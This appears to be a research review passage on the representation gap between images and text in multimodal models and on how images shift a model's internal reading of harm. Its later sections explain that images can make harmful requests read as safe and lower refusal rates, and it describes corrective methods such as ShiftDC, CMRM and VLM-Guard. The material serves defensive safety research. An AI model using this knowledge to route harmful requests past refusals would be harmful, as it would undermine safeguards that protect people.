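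Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, reproduced the result in two Gemma models but not in LLaMA-3.1-8B, where image tokens remained unlike text at every depth. They then trained the adapter with an additional loss that penalized image tokens the text autoencoders couldn't rebuild. This aligned images with text from the first layer in all three models, but the earlier alignment didn't reliably improve their answers. Most of LLaMA's benchmark scores rose, most of the smaller Gemma's fell slightly, and the larger Gemma's results were mixed.

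However, it can allow concepts learned from text to work on images. In one example, Kravets and colleagues added the text feature for danger to the tokens covering a dog, and the model's answer to whether the dog was safe to approach changed from yes to no. They tested this steering more systematically in the smaller Gemma by replacing one object with another and scoring the resulting descriptions from 0 to 2. The additional loss raised the score from 0.06 to 1.46 with DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions, but lowered it from 0.38 to 0.18 with CLIP.

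Kravets and colleagues attribute CLIP's poor result to weak localization. The token that most strongly activated an object's feature lay on that object 93% of the time with DINOv2 but only 20% with CLIP. This is hard to reconcile with the localized information that Neo and colleagues found in LLaVA-1.5, which also uses CLIP. The language model may account for some of the difference, because CLIP's localization improved when Kravets and colleagues used larger ones.

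*LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) presents the biggest challenge to late alignment. It compared each image token with the hidden states of words in about 3 million captions, taken from several layers of the same language model. A word's hidden state reflects its sentence, so "stories" in a caption about a building means floors. GPT-5 judged whether any of the five nearest words described the picture. Across 15 models and all the layers examined, 68% of image tokens passed this test, compared with 24% using the logit lens and 32% using plain word embeddings. Most image tokens had a sensible match even at the input.

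The test is easy to pass, since one good match in five is enough and that match may refer to something elsewhere in the picture. A nearest neighbour can also be far away, as in the earlier four-vector example, so image tokens can have meaningful neighbours among the text tokens while the two groups remain clearly separate.

*LatentLens* also offers a way to reconcile its result with the earlier ones. Image tokens at the input most resembled the hidden states of text from around layers 8 to 16. The adapter seems to encode meaning in the form that text reaches only after several layers. If so, an image's content is present from the start, but the early layers may be unable to use it because they normally receive plain word embeddings. Krojer and colleagues didn't test whether the matches affect the model's answers.

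Closer resemblance to text can hide what an image token represents. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) found image tokens in late layers that decoded to commas and words such as "a" and "in". Removing a component common to text made them decode to "bench" and "refrigerator" instead.

### Separate circuits and back-patching

To test whether late alignment affects answers, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, gave three models the same five tasks in images and in text. The tasks included counting objects, adding numbers and deciding whether a scene was happy, sad or neutral. For each version, the researchers identified a circuit, the smallest set of attention heads and neurons that accounted for at least 80% of the model's performance.

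On average, the image and text circuits shared only 18% of their components. Yet swapping the parts that processed the question, or the parts that produced the answer, between the circuits caused little loss in performance. Swapping the parts that processed the picture or its text equivalent reduced performance to the level of random components. The models thus processed the two formats differently at first but similarly later.

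Shukor and Cord had found that images and text use largely the same weights. However, they kept 50 to 70% of the weights, choosing them partly by size, so large weights would tend to appear in every selection. The circuits contained only 7% of components for text and 15% for images, chosen by their effect on the answer. Both results could hold if a model uses much the same weights for both formats while a few specialized components determine each answer.

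Nikankin and colleagues found that image tokens became most similar to their text equivalents only after later positions had already collected information from them. They therefore tried back-patching, which has three steps:

1. Run the model on the image and save the image tokens' hidden states from a late layer.
2. Run it again, and put the saved states in place of the image tokens' hidden states at an early layer.
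3. Let the remaining layers continue from there.

Back-patching raised accuracy on images by an average of 4.6 percentage points and closed about 32% of the gap with accuracy on text. Of the five tasks, judging a scene's mood is the closest to a value judgement. On that task, back-patching added 2.1 points for Qwen2-VL-7B, 5.5 for Gemma-3-12B and 17.8 for Pixtral-12B.

This is causal evidence that image information arrives too late for some tasks. It is weaker evidence that the gains come from resemblance to text, because back-patching also gives the image tokens more processing. As a control, the researchers back-patched the text versions, and the gains were smaller in 79% of cases. But the models already did better on text, so they had less room to improve. The reported gains also come from the best of many combinations of layers, so some improvement is likely by chance.

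### Models trained on images from the start

Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrow Gate*, found that the gap persists in Chameleon and Emu3, which learned from images and text together from the beginning. They call these models natively multimodal because both were trained without a pretrained language model or a CLIP-based encoder and can generate images as well as text. The table compares them with a later LLaVA model whose language model had been fine-tuned on images. In the last column, 1 means that every cluster of hidden states contains only images or only text.

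| Model | Image–text cosine, early layers | Image–text cosine, late layers | Cluster purity, late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | below 0.10 | below 0.10 | 1 |
| Emu3 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.2 | 0.5 | about 0.6 |

Chameleon and Emu3 still perform well on questions about images. They pass most of the information about an image through a single token that marks its end. Blocking text from attending to this token harmed their captions more than blocking it from attending to all the image tokens. In LLaVA, the information flowed through many image tokens instead.

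The ability to generate images can't alone explain the separation, because two other image generators in the study, Janus and VILA-U, behaved like LLaVA. Both were built on a pretrained language model and used an encoder already aligned with text. Chameleon and Emu3 had neither, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters. The results also may not apply to newer models described as native, many of which still have a separate image encoder. Gemma 3 has one, although Nikankin and colleagues describe the model as trained on images from scratch, and it was one of the three models in which they found separate circuits.

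Multimodal training can also make a model's performance on text-only tasks depend on the direction between its image and text vectors. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) computed the difference between the average text and image vectors in ten model configurations. They then removed the component along this direction from each hidden state while the model answered questions without images. In Chameleon-7B, accuracy at following written directions fell by 27.6 points, while accuracy on logical expressions rose by 5.6. None of the 101 random directions they tested had a comparable effect, and removing the same direction had little effect in LLaMA-7B, a text-only model.

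The direction of the modality offset can therefore carry information that a model uses. Re-centring isn't necessarily as harmful as the deletion, because it preserves the differences between text tokens, whereas Zhang and colleagues removed those differences along the chosen direction. The layers where the deletion did the most harm also varied, from layers 3–8 in three Qwen3-VL models to layer 21 and beyond in models with a separate pathway for generating images, so a finding about the "early" or "late" layers of one model may not hold for another.

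### When a judgement could come too early

Information in these models moves only from lower layers to higher ones. If a model first identifies a bomb in a picture at layer 18, layer 10 can't use that information, even when processing later tokens. The information can reach the lower layers only if the model writes it out, because the word "bomb" then enters the first layer as ordinary text. This could be one reason most models in the Moral Dilemma Simulation remained sensitive to the number of lives when they answered from their own descriptions of a picture, although the written analysis may also have helped.

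The same limit could make a model apply its values inconsistently. Suppose that training on text has created a computation at layer 10 that detects dangerous requests and leads to a refusal. It would detect a typed request for bomb-making instructions. But if the request depends on a picture whose content takes a readable form only at layer 18, the computation might not detect the danger, and the model could help to build the bomb even though it could describe it correctly.

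This explanation holds only if the value-related computation runs before the image becomes readable to it. It would be wrong if refusal depends mainly on late layers, or if early layers can already use the meanings that *LatentLens* found at the input. Back-patching, which copies later hidden states into an earlier layer, can test the explanation directly. If timing is the problem, back-patching should make the model refuse more harmful images without refusing more harmless ones.

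## Does the distance between image and text representations explain why answers differ?

Distance alone is a poor explanation, because two inputs can be far apart inside a model and still lead to the same answer, or be close together but on opposite sides of the boundary between two answers. The clearest evidence comes from tasks such as exam questions and algebra, where researchers can hold the content constant and check the answers more easily than with moral dilemmas.

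### The same question in three forms

van Sprang and colleagues called their main benchmark REST. It takes questions from three existing tests, on academic subjects (MMLU), school science (ARC) and arithmetic word problems (GSM-Symbolic). It adds 150 new sets of equations that no model could have seen in training. The consistency score is the share of questions that a model answers the same way as text, as an image of the text and as a mixture of the two. The main results cover only the questions that it could also transcribe without error.

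The researchers also calculated a failure rate:

failure rate = questions solved in only one or two forms / questions solved in at least one form

Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 questions in all three forms, 20 in one or two forms, and 20 in none. Its failure rate is 20 of the 80 questions it solves in at least one form, or 25%. Repeating the same wrong answer counts toward consistency but doesn't improve the failure rate.

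A harder version, REST+, has 1,085 MMLU questions, each shown as text and as ten images that vary in font, resolution and colour. The table shows the results for all 15 models as percentages.

| Model | REST consistency | REST failure rate | REST+ consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 90.7 | 8.7 | 67.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.3 | 8.9 | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 84.7 | 13.6 | 69.4 |
| InternVL3-14B | 78.4 | 19.6 | 72.1 |
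| Gemma-3-12B | 75.8 | 21.3 | 53.2 |
| Mistral-Small | 73.6 | 23.9 | 61.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.3 | 26.0 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.6 | 31.7 | 53.9 |
| Gemini-2.5 Flash Lite | 54.3 | 40.3 | 63.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 53.9 | 42.3 | 36.8 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Small | 35.9 | 60.9 | 24.5 |
| InternVL3-2B | 32.9 | 63.7 | 31.8 |
| Phi-3.5 | 19.4 | 79.3 | 14.1 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 82.3 | 11.3 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 6.6 | 98.0 | 5.8 |

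Misreading explains little of the inconsistency. Adding back the questions that models had transcribed wrongly lowered REST consistency by at most 1.6 percentage points. Size also made little difference among the larger models. The 78-billion-parameter InternVL3 scored 80.8%, compared with 78.4% for the 14-billion version, and Qwen2.5-VL scored slightly lower with 72 billion parameters than with 32 billion.

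Some of the lowest scores seem to reflect general instability more than an effect of images. On MMLU, Phi-4 answered 47.0% of questions correctly as text, 44.2% in mixed form and 31.4% as images. If its results in the three forms were independent, it would solve 6.5% of the questions in all three and 80% in at least one. The actual figures were about 8% and 80%. Phi-4 might have been almost as inconsistent if the researchers had only reworded the text, but REST doesn't include that comparison. GPT-5-mini was much more consistent, solving about 81% of the MMLU questions in all three forms, compared with the 68% expected if its results were independent.

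Nearly all the models did better with text overall, but the advantage could reverse between tasks. InternVL3-2B scored 61.6% with text and 56.6% with images on MMLU, but 14.0% with text and 33.3% with images on the equations. If a fixed distance between image and text representations caused these differences, it would have to lower image scores relative to text on MMLU and raise them on the equations.

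### Images that disagree with each other

A gap between images and text also can't explain why a model answers two images of the same question differently. REST+ shows that this happens often. GPT-5-mini's consistency was 84.0% across the highest-resolution images, but 67.6% across all ten. If its answers to the images had always matched one another, adding images wouldn't have lowered the score.

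van Sprang and colleagues found something similar with chess. They asked yes-or-no questions about positions, such as whether a bishop could capture a pawn in one move, and gave each position as text, as a simple drawing of the board and as a photograph. GPT-5-mini was right 96.4% of the time with text, 94.0% with drawings and 61.5% with photographs. The large drop was between two kinds of image. Photographs of a board are harder to read, so much of this drop may come from perception.

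Having models copy out the question before answering comes close to testing the geometric explanation. If models fail because image tokens lie far from text tokens, copying should help, because the copied words enter the first layer as ordinary text. It raised Qwen2.5-VL-32B's accuracy on the equations from about 75% to 85%. But InternVL3-2B fell from 33.3% to 9.3% on the same equations, and DeepSeek-VL2-Small fell from 51.2% to 38.1% on MMLU. Copying was therefore not a general remedy, although the models could still have relied on the image, which stayed in the input.

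### A similarity score that ignores distance

van Sprang and colleagues also looked for a link between consistency and the models' hidden states, which they could read only in the 11 open models. They used 1,000 photographs from ImageNet and their labels. Each label appeared both as text and as an image of the printed word. For each input, they averaged the hidden states of the relevant tokens at every layer. They then checked whether each image's average had a higher cosine similarity to its own label than to any other:

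similarity score = images whose most similar text is their own label / all images

They calculated this score at each layer and kept the highest. Models with higher scores tended to be more consistent on REST. The paper's abstract suggests that inconsistent reasoning arises when images and text "occupy distinct regions of the joint space".

The similarity score is a retrieval accuracy, so it depends only on which text ranks first for each image, not on how far apart the image and text clusters are. In the earlier four-vector example, the image and text centroids are 1.6 apart, but each image is still more similar to its own description than to the other one, so the score would be 100%. It would also be 100% if the two clusters coincided and those rankings held. The correlation therefore links consistency to how well a model matches individual images with words, and it could hold whether or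 not the gap is wide.

A better model may simply recognise more objects and also solve more questions in every form. Van Sprang and colleagues found that models with higher scores on MMMU, a general test of questions about images, also tended to be more consistent on REST. The 11 open models come from only six families, so it's hard to separate the effect of similarity from that of general ability. The comparison is also between whole models, so it doesn't show that a model fails on the particular questions whose image and text representations match badly.

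The researchers leave open whether the distance between image and text representations causes the answers to differ. They propose training a model to make its image and text representations more similar, then testing whether its answers become more consistent.

### Replacing words with pictures

*TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) kept most of each question as text and replaced some of its words with pictures. For instance, a question about drawing aces from a pack of cards would contain pictures of the cards and the aces. The study tested 42 models on 1,516 MMLU questions, with an average of 4.6 pictures per question.

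Every model did worse with the pictures. The drop in accuracy averaged 19.6 percentage points and ranged from 4.2 for Gemini-3-Flash to 47.4 for InternVL2-8B. Hua and colleagues call this drop the "modality gap", but they didn't measure any distances between vectors.

Some of the drop probably reflects information lost in the pictures. Two people checked 213 of them and picked the intended concept from four options 92.0% and 89.2% of the time. A typical question has more than four pictures, so even a 10% rate of unclear pictures could affect a third of the questions, although the errors were concentrated in subjects such as virology and chemistry. The researchers may also have widened the drop by keeping only questions that another model, Gemini-2.0-Flash, answered correctly as text. Choosing the questions with GPT-5-mini instead did not change the ranking of nine models.

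Two controls on the same nine models narrow down the cause. In the first, Hua and colleagues restored the original words and added blank white images of the same size as the pictures. Accuracy stayed within one point of the text-only result, so the extra image tokens weren't the problem. In the second, they replaced each word with an image of the printed word:

| Model | Text | Printed words as images | Pictures |
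|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.0% | 97.6% | 90.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.4% | 97.6% | 92.6% |
| InternVL3-78B | 94.3% | 87.3% | 68.5% |
| InternVL3-1B | 50.2% | 29.7% | 28.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 71.0% | 31.5% | 30.1% |

For seven of the nine models, most of the drop came when pictures replaced images of printed words. Giving these models a word as an image instead of as text accounted for 0.4 to 7.0 points of the drop. For the other two, InternVL3-1B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, nearly all of the drop came from this change from text to images of words.

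These results don't rule out a geometric explanation, because printed words may lie closer to text inside a model than pictures do. In the ImageNet experiment, images of printed labels had higher similarity scores with the text labels than photographs did. Testing this explanation would require measuring hidden states on the TokenSwap questions.

Each model probably doesn't have a single gap that determines its losses on every task. Hua and colleagues compared eight of the models' results with their results on SEAM, an earlier benchmark that presents chess, chemistry, music and graph problems in text and visual notation. Models that were more accurate on one benchmark were usually more accurate on the other, with correlations of 0.81 for text and 0.91 for images. The drop in accuracy from text to images on one benchmark, however, was unrelated to the drop on the other (correlation −0.03).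 But when they put their own pictures into questions from an arithmetic test, the drops were closely correlated with those on MMLU (0.98 across nine models). The size of the loss therefore seems to depend heavily on the kind of image.

### What training with pictures changed

Reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering, lost 10.1 points on average, while the others lost 25.5. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the reasoning version lost 10.9 points and the ordinary one lost 18.4. Asking ordinary models to think step by step didn't reliably reduce the drop, which grew by about 3 points for Qwen3-VL-4B and shrank by a similar amount for the 8-billion-parameter version. Training compute mattered less, since ten times as much was associated with a drop only 2.8 points smaller.

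Hua and colleagues then took 116,722 text instructions, replaced an average of 1.75 concepts in each with pictures, and left the answers unchanged. They added these examples to LLaVA's instruction data, which they used in place of Qwen2-VL-7B's own unreleased data, and fine-tuned a pretrained Qwen2-VL-7B on the mixture. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy with the same instructions in text only.

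When pictures replaced words in the test, Qwen2-VL-7B lost 23.2 points after training on the LLaVA data alone, 26.8 after training with the extra text added, and 16.7 after training with the picture version of the same instructions instead. The instructions and answers were identical in the last two cases, so the pictures must account for the difference. More text training could therefore leave a model less consistent across modalities.

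In a smaller run with InternVL3-8B, the drop shrank similarly, from 30.3 to 23.0 points. It shrank because the model's accuracy with pictures rose from 43.8% to 51.8%, while its accuracy with text hardly changed. For Qwen2-VL-7B, scores on three standard tests of image understanding stayed about the same.

The benefit didn't always carry over to other kinds of images. Training Qwen2-VL-7B on pictures of printed words raised its accuracy at reading such words from 90.0% to 92.7%, but its accuracy on questions with natural pictures fell slightly, from 44.7% to 43.9%.

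This training reduced the inconsistency without an obvious drawback, but it's unclear how. The image and text representations may have moved closer together, or the model may have learned to use image representations that stayed where they were. Hua and colleagues would have needed to compare the hidden states before and after training to tell which happened.

### Directions that carry an answer

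Cho and Park compared sound and images in Qwen2.5-Omni, Gemma-4-E4B and MiniCPM-o 4.5, three omni models that process text, images and sound. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions, one with 1,350 questions and one with 465. The models gave different answers to the sound and image versions of between 23% and 70% of the questions, depending on the model and the set.

The analysis begins with the hidden state h at the last position of the prompt, just before the model chooses A, B, C or D. A linear probe computes a score for each letter c:

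score(c) = w_c · h + b_c

The probe predicts that the model will choose the letter with the highest score, whether or not that letter is correct. Adding the same number to all four scores wouldn't change the prediction, so only the differences between the scores matter. Three directions are enough to describe those differences, and Cho and Park call the space spanned by these directions the answer subspace.

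They then split each hidden state into a part inside this subspace and a remainder r:

r = h − QQᵀh

where the columns of Q are the three directions, at right angles to one another and with length 1. In a simpler case with one answer direction, the first entry, the state (2, 1, 7) would split into (2, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 7).

At the final layer, a probe using only the answer subspace recovered the model's choice 94 to nearly 100% of the time. When the researchers shuffled which option went with which letter, the probe matched the model's new choice in 95 to 99% of cases.

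### Directions that predict disagreement

Cho and Park's probe predicted disagreement using the remainder from each version and the difference between them. They call the two directions they extracted from this probe the disagreement subspace. At the final layer, a probe on the full remainder had a balanced accuracy of 0.66 to 0.73, compared with 0.50 to 0.65 for one confined to the answer subspace (chance is 0.5). They conclude that the information predicting disagreement lies mostly outside the answer subspace.

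That conclusion depends on the type of probe. Suppose there are only two options, with A at +1 and B at −1 along the answer direction, and each pair lists the sound's position and then the image's. The answers match at (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), and differ at (+1, −1) and (−1, +1). No weighted sum of the two positions can separate matching from differing answers, because both groups have the same average, (0, 0). The distance between the positions does separate them, since it is 0 when the answers match and 2 when they differ. The answer subspace contains nearly all the information about whether two answers differ, but a linear probe can't extract it by comparing them.

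When the model gave different answers to the sound and image versions, the two versions were typically 1.9 to 5.3 times as far apart in the answer subspace as when it gave the same answer.

Cho and Park also tested whether their disagreement signal was just the offset between sound and images. A probe identified each input's modality with perfect accuracy, and the direction it used was almost at right angles to both subspaces, with cosines of 0.065 or less. Removing the average offset changed the disagreement probe's accuracy by at most 0.003.

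The second of these checks is weaker than it looks. If removing the offset means subtracting the same vector from every image, a linear probe can compensate by changing its constant term, so its accuracy should stay almost the same whatever the offset contains. The right angle is better evidence, but a long offset can still affect answers when its cosine with an answer direction is small. For example, an offset 100 units long with a cosine of 0.05 would move every input 5 units along that direction.

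### Creating disagreement

In Cho and Park's interventions, pushing a hidden state along the answer directions changed most answers, while pushing it along the disagreement directions changed almost none. This contrast is partly due to how they scaled the pushes. They measured each push in standard deviations of its own subspace, and for Qwen2.5-Omni on the larger set, one standard deviation was 7.24 units in the answer subspace and 0.84 in the disagreement subspace. A push of 40 standard deviations was about 290 units long in the answer subspace and 34 in the disagreement subspace. When the push in the answer subspace was only about 36 units long, it changed 9% of answers, compared with 1.5% for the 34-unit push in the disagreement subspace. The answer directions still had more effect, but the difference is much smaller than the headline 98% versus 1.5%.

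In the most relevant experiment, Cho and Park used 60 items from each combination of model and question set, choosing only items whose sound and image versions had led to the same answer. They shifted the answer subspace for one version only, or for both by the same amount. The table shows how often this made the two answers differ, with the range across the six combinations.

| Size of push, in standard deviations | One version pushed | Both versions pushed |
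|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0–5% | 3–20% |
| 5 | 0–22% | 8–33% |
| 10 | 2–87% | 18–55% |
| 20 | 37–100% | 7–60% |
| 40 | 77–100% | 5–25% |

At the largest size, pushing one version created far more disagreement than pushing both. This is causal evidence that placing two versions differently along the answer directions can make a model answer them differently.

With small pushes, the result was reversed. Suppose a model answers A below 0 and B above 0, and the two versions of a question start at −1 and −4. Pushing both by 2 moves them to 1 and −2, so the answers now differ though the versions are still 3 apart. Pushing only the second version would leave both answers at A. The same push to both modalities can therefore produce different answers if one version starts closer to the boundary.

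Natural disagreements also involve much smaller displacements. Versions with different answers were typically 2.1 to 2.9 standard deviations apart in the answer subspace, less than a tenth of the largest push, and pushes of 2 standard deviations rarely created disagreement. When Cho and Park deleted the answer subspace from the hidden state, at most 9 of 240 answers changed in any combination. Later layers may be able to recover the answer from the rest of the state. If so, these three directions can change an answer but are not the only part of the state that carries it.

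Pushing along the answer directions also had little effect before the answer had formed. The largest push changed 89 to 100 of 100 answers when applied about three-quarters of the way through the models, but only 0 to 3 at an earlier layer. The difference in position may therefore be a late result of an earlier failure, such as missing a detail in the image. A more direct test would take items where the answers naturally differ, move the image version to the sound version's position along the answer directions, and check whether the answers then match. Repeating this at earlier layers could help locate where the two versions start to diverge.

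Cho and Park compared sound with images, so they didn't test how images differ from text. Their questions also weren't about harm, and refusing a request may depend on different directions in the representation space than answering a multiple-choice question with four options.

### Which kind of displacement matters

The evidence suggests that differences in answers depend more on where representations lie along the directions that affect the answer than on the total distance between image and text representations. The offset between modalities can still matter if part of it lies along those directions, but any answers it changes should then change the same way. Suppose a model answers yes above 0 and no below, and four texts lie at −3, −1, 1 and 3 along one of these directions. If turning them into images adds 2 to each, they move to −1, 1, 3 and 5. The second answer changes from no to yes,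 and this shift cannot change any answer from yes to no.

In the moral dilemmas, LLaVA-v1.6-34B shifted from almost always answering no to almost always answering yes, which is consistent with an offset along the answer direction. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's algebra results don't show this pattern. It solved nearly the same number of problems whether they were presented as text or as images, but often not the same ones, so changing the format must have helped on some problems and hurt on others. Re-centring could correct a uniform push towards yes, but it wouldn't reliably correct displacements that vary between images.

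## How does an image shift a model's internal reading of harm?

An image changes a model's reading of harm only if it moves the hidden state along the harm direction. In LLaVA-1.5 and some other older models, images push harmful requests towards the harmless side, and correcting the hidden states makes the models refuse more often. Researchers disagree about whether these models fail to recognise the harm or recognise it and answer anyway.

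Let w be a harm direction of length 1. The harm score of a hidden state h is then w · h. If adding an image moves the state by d, the new score is

w · (h + d) = w · h + w · d

The score therefore changes by w · d, so even a long movement at right angles to w has no effect.

### A threshold set on text

In the earlier four-vector example, the modality offset is at right angles to the difference between the harmful and harmless means, so an image and its description get the same harm score.

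Real data are rarely so symmetrical. Suppose the harmful texts used to find the direction had a third entry of −0.9 and the harmless ones −0.7. The difference of means would then be (1.2, 0, −0.2), which has a component along the modality axis. A classifier trained on the original two descriptions could put even more weight on that axis, because their third entries are equal and weighting them wouldn't make the descriptions any harder to separate.

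The table shows two strongly tilted directions, each with its threshold halfway between the two descriptions. Scaling the directions to length 1 would divide every score and threshold by √2, so no verdict would change.

| Input | Score along (1, 0, −1) | Score along (1, 0, 1) | Either direction, after re-centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful description | 1.4 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Harmless description | 0.2 | −1.4 | −0.6 |
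| Harmful image | −0.2 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Harmless image | −1.4 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Threshold | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |

Both images fall below the threshold along (1, 0, −1) and read as safe, but both read as harmful along (1, 0, 1). Re-centring corrects both errors.

In every column, the harmful image scores 1.2 more than the harmless one. A constant offset can put a threshold in the wrong place, but it can't make harmful and harmless images harder to tell apart. So a probe trained on images should do as well as one trained on text. If it does worse, images must also differ from text in some other way.

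### Probes in LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4

Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) ran both kinds of probe in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*. They studied two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, and read the hidden state of the prompt's last token.

The controls used a caption in place of each image, because deleting the image would also have deleted its content. The model under test wrote each caption after seeing the request and the image. The two versions of each input had the same request and similar content, but one had an image and the other was all text.

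The harmful requests came from MM-SafetyBench, which measures whether models comply with harmful requests accompanied by images. In the version used here, the harmful content was only in the image. The harmless requests came from LLaVA's training data.

| Probe trained on | Probe tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Captioned text | Captioned text | about 90% |
| Images | Images | about 65% |
| Captioned text | Images | about 60% |

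The text-trained probe classified about 95% of harmless image inputs as safe, but also about 70% of harmful ones. The direction (1, 0, −1) produces the same lopsided errors in the example. Zou and colleagues conclude that images cause the model to represent requests as safer than they are.

However, a constant offset can't explain why probes trained on images reached only 65%. Either the shift varies from image to image, or the last token holds less information about harm when the harm is in an image. Re-centring would probably help little, because it amounts to using the text probe with a new threshold, and even probes trained on the images did poorly.

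The figures are also rough. Each class had 160 instructions, with only 32 used for testing, although each instruction came with three kinds of image. The harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets, so some of the 90% could reflect differences in style or subject.

Besides changing the format, captions may make a picture's content available to the early layers. A harmful image could then lie further towards the safe side than its caption even if the model had no general bias towards reading images as safe.

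A blank image is a cleaner test because it has no content for the model to miss. When Zou and colleagues added one to the harmful captioned texts, the hidden states still moved somewhat towards the safe side, so part of the shift comes from having an image at all.

They also compared the average shift with the safe direction, separately for requests the model answered and requests it refused. The cosine similarity was above 0.7 for the answered requests and below 0.2 for the refused ones. The association is strong, but the model's failure to extract the harmful detail could cause both the shift and the answer.

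### ShiftDC: a correction based on captions

To test whether the shift matters for behaviour, Zou and colleagues built ShiftDC, which removes the part of it that lies along the safe direction. Let s be the average harmless text state minus the average harmful one. For each new input, the method calculates the shift m between the captioned and image versions, then corrects the image version:

m = h_image − h_caption

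h′ = h_image − [(m · s) / (s · s)] s

Suppose s is (1, 0), the captioned version is at (−2, 3) and the image version is at (1, 8). The shift from caption to image is (3, 5), of which (3, 0) lies along s. Subtracting (3, 0) from the image version gives a corrected state of (−2, 8), which has the caption's first entry and the image's second.

The same happens with any numbers. Taking the dot product of the second equation with s gives

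h′ · s = h_image · s − m · s = h_caption · s

ShiftDC therefore gives the image version exactly the harm score of its caption at each layer it corrects, which is different from removing a constant offset. If the model treats a harmful image as safe because it missed the image's content, the caption can supply the missing information. The method's success thus shows that this score influences refusal, but not why the image version had the wrong score.

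The table gives unsafe rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B, averaged over the eight MM-SafetyBench categories that cover clear harms such as fraud and hate speech. The middle column shows results for ECSO, an earlier method that replaces the image with a caption. Zou and colleagues counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as unsafe, which probably overstates the rates.

| Kind of image | No correction | Caption replaces image | ShiftDC |
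|---|---|---|---|
| Generated picture | 18% | 9% | 8% |
| Printed words | 53% | 13% | 10% |
| Picture with printed words | 53% | 19% | 10% |

Replacing the image with a caption produced most of the improvement, as expected from the algebra. Generated pictures led to unsafe responses no more often than the benchmark's text-only questions, which had an unsafe rate of 22%. The large increase came from images containing words, so it can't be fully explained by a general push towards safety from the mere presence of an image.

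In the other five categories, which include legal opinions and financial advice, the model rarely refused even text-only requests. With the combined images, its unsafe rate stayed above 92% after correction. Giving an image the harm score of its caption can't trigger a refusal that the caption itself wouldn't.

ShiftDC's advantage over captions is that it leaves the rest of the image's representation in place. On MM-Vet, a general test of questions about images, LLaVA scored 30.5 without correction, 30.4 with ShiftDC and 25.4 with captions alone. On MME, a test of perception and reasoning, LLaVA's scores hardly changed. Zou and colleagues also asked four models whether harmless requests were harmful, and ShiftDC raised the rate of false alarms by at most 1.6 percentage points. Its main drawback is delay, since the model has to write a caption and process the captioned request before answering.

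### CMRM: removing the whole shift

ShiftDC removes only the harm-related part of the shift. An earlier method, CMRM, removes everything that adding a meaningless image does to the hidden state. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*:

h′ = h_image + α(h_text − h_blank)

Here h_text is the state for the request without an image, h_blank is the state for the same request with a blank or noisy image, and α sets the strength of the correction. One can calculate the difference for each input or use a single shared direction for all of them. Using a shared direction is the closest of these methods to re-centring.

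Liu and colleagues mainly used VLSafe, which measures whether models refuse requests whose harm is entirely in the text. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe responses 1.9% of the time without images and 61.5% of the time with them. Even a blank image raised the rate to 56.9%. Because the text itself was harmful, missed visual content can't explain this failure.

CMRM reduced the 61.5% to 3.2% with a separate correction for each input and to 5.4% with the shared correction. The per-input result is almost guaranteed for a blank image. If h_image equals h_blank and α is 1, the formula returns h_text, so the model should behave much as it does without an image. The result for ordinary images is more informative, and the shared correction's success suggests that much of the shift is the same across inputs.

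This is good causal evidence that the shift affects refusal in LLaVA, but CMRM changes the whole state, so it can't show which part matters. It also doesn't show that the distance between image tokens and word embeddings caused the shift. Fine-tuning on questions about images may have trained LLaVA to answer helpfully when it is given an image, which would also move the last token's hidden state whenever an image is present.

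The two methods work best in different layers. ShiftDC did best when applied from the middle layers to the last, and worst when it started at the first layer. CMRM did best when applied to all 32 layers, with an unsafe rate of 4.3% on VLSafe, compared with 16.9% when applied only to layers 5 to 24. This is probably because ShiftDC needs a clear harm direction, which is hard to find in the early layers, while CMRM doesn't use one.

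### VLM-Guard: a direction from the language model

*VLM-GUARD* (2025) takes its harm directions from the text-only language model inside LLaVA-1.5-7B, using 64 harmful and 64 harmless questions. It then needs no caption or blank image for each new input. The paper describes two operations. One removes the part of a hidden state that lies along the harm directions. The other strengthens that part, but only if the state has a positive score along the main harm direction:

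h* = h + α · g · hVᵀV

Here hVᵀV is the part of h along the harm directions, α sets the strength, and the gate g is 1 for a positive score and 0 otherwise. Removing the harm component should erase differences in harm, while strengthening it should push harmful inputs towards refusal, so the safety gains more plausibly come from the gated operation.

On 100 harmful requests, the unsafe rate was 15% for text alone and 34% with a blank image. VLM-Guard reduced these rates to 4% and 6%. Since the text-only rate also fell, the method does more than undo the effect of an image. On requests that depended on both image and text, it reduced the unsafe rate from 72% to 6%. Perplexity, which measures how predictable the responses are to another language model, rose only from 12.2 to 13.1 with the blank image. This suggests that the responses remained fluent, but it doesn't show whether any were unnecessary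 refusals.

The paper attributes the blurred difference between harmful and harmless requests to the modality gap, but it doesn't test this by varying the gap on its own. The method's gate also has to detect a harmful request after the image has been added. If the image had erased the harm signal, the gate would have stayed closed and the method would have had no effect. The method worked with a blank image, which suggests that a usable signal remained, at least when the harm was in the text.

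### Recognising harm without refusing

A model needs more than a harm signal to refuse. *HARC* (2026) examined text-only language models and found that their harm and refusal directions differ in certain layers, most of all in the late layers of LLaMA-3.1-8B. An input can therefore have a high harm score and a low refusal score. An image that moves the state by d affects the two separately:

change in harm score = w_harm · d

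change in refusal score = w_refusal · d

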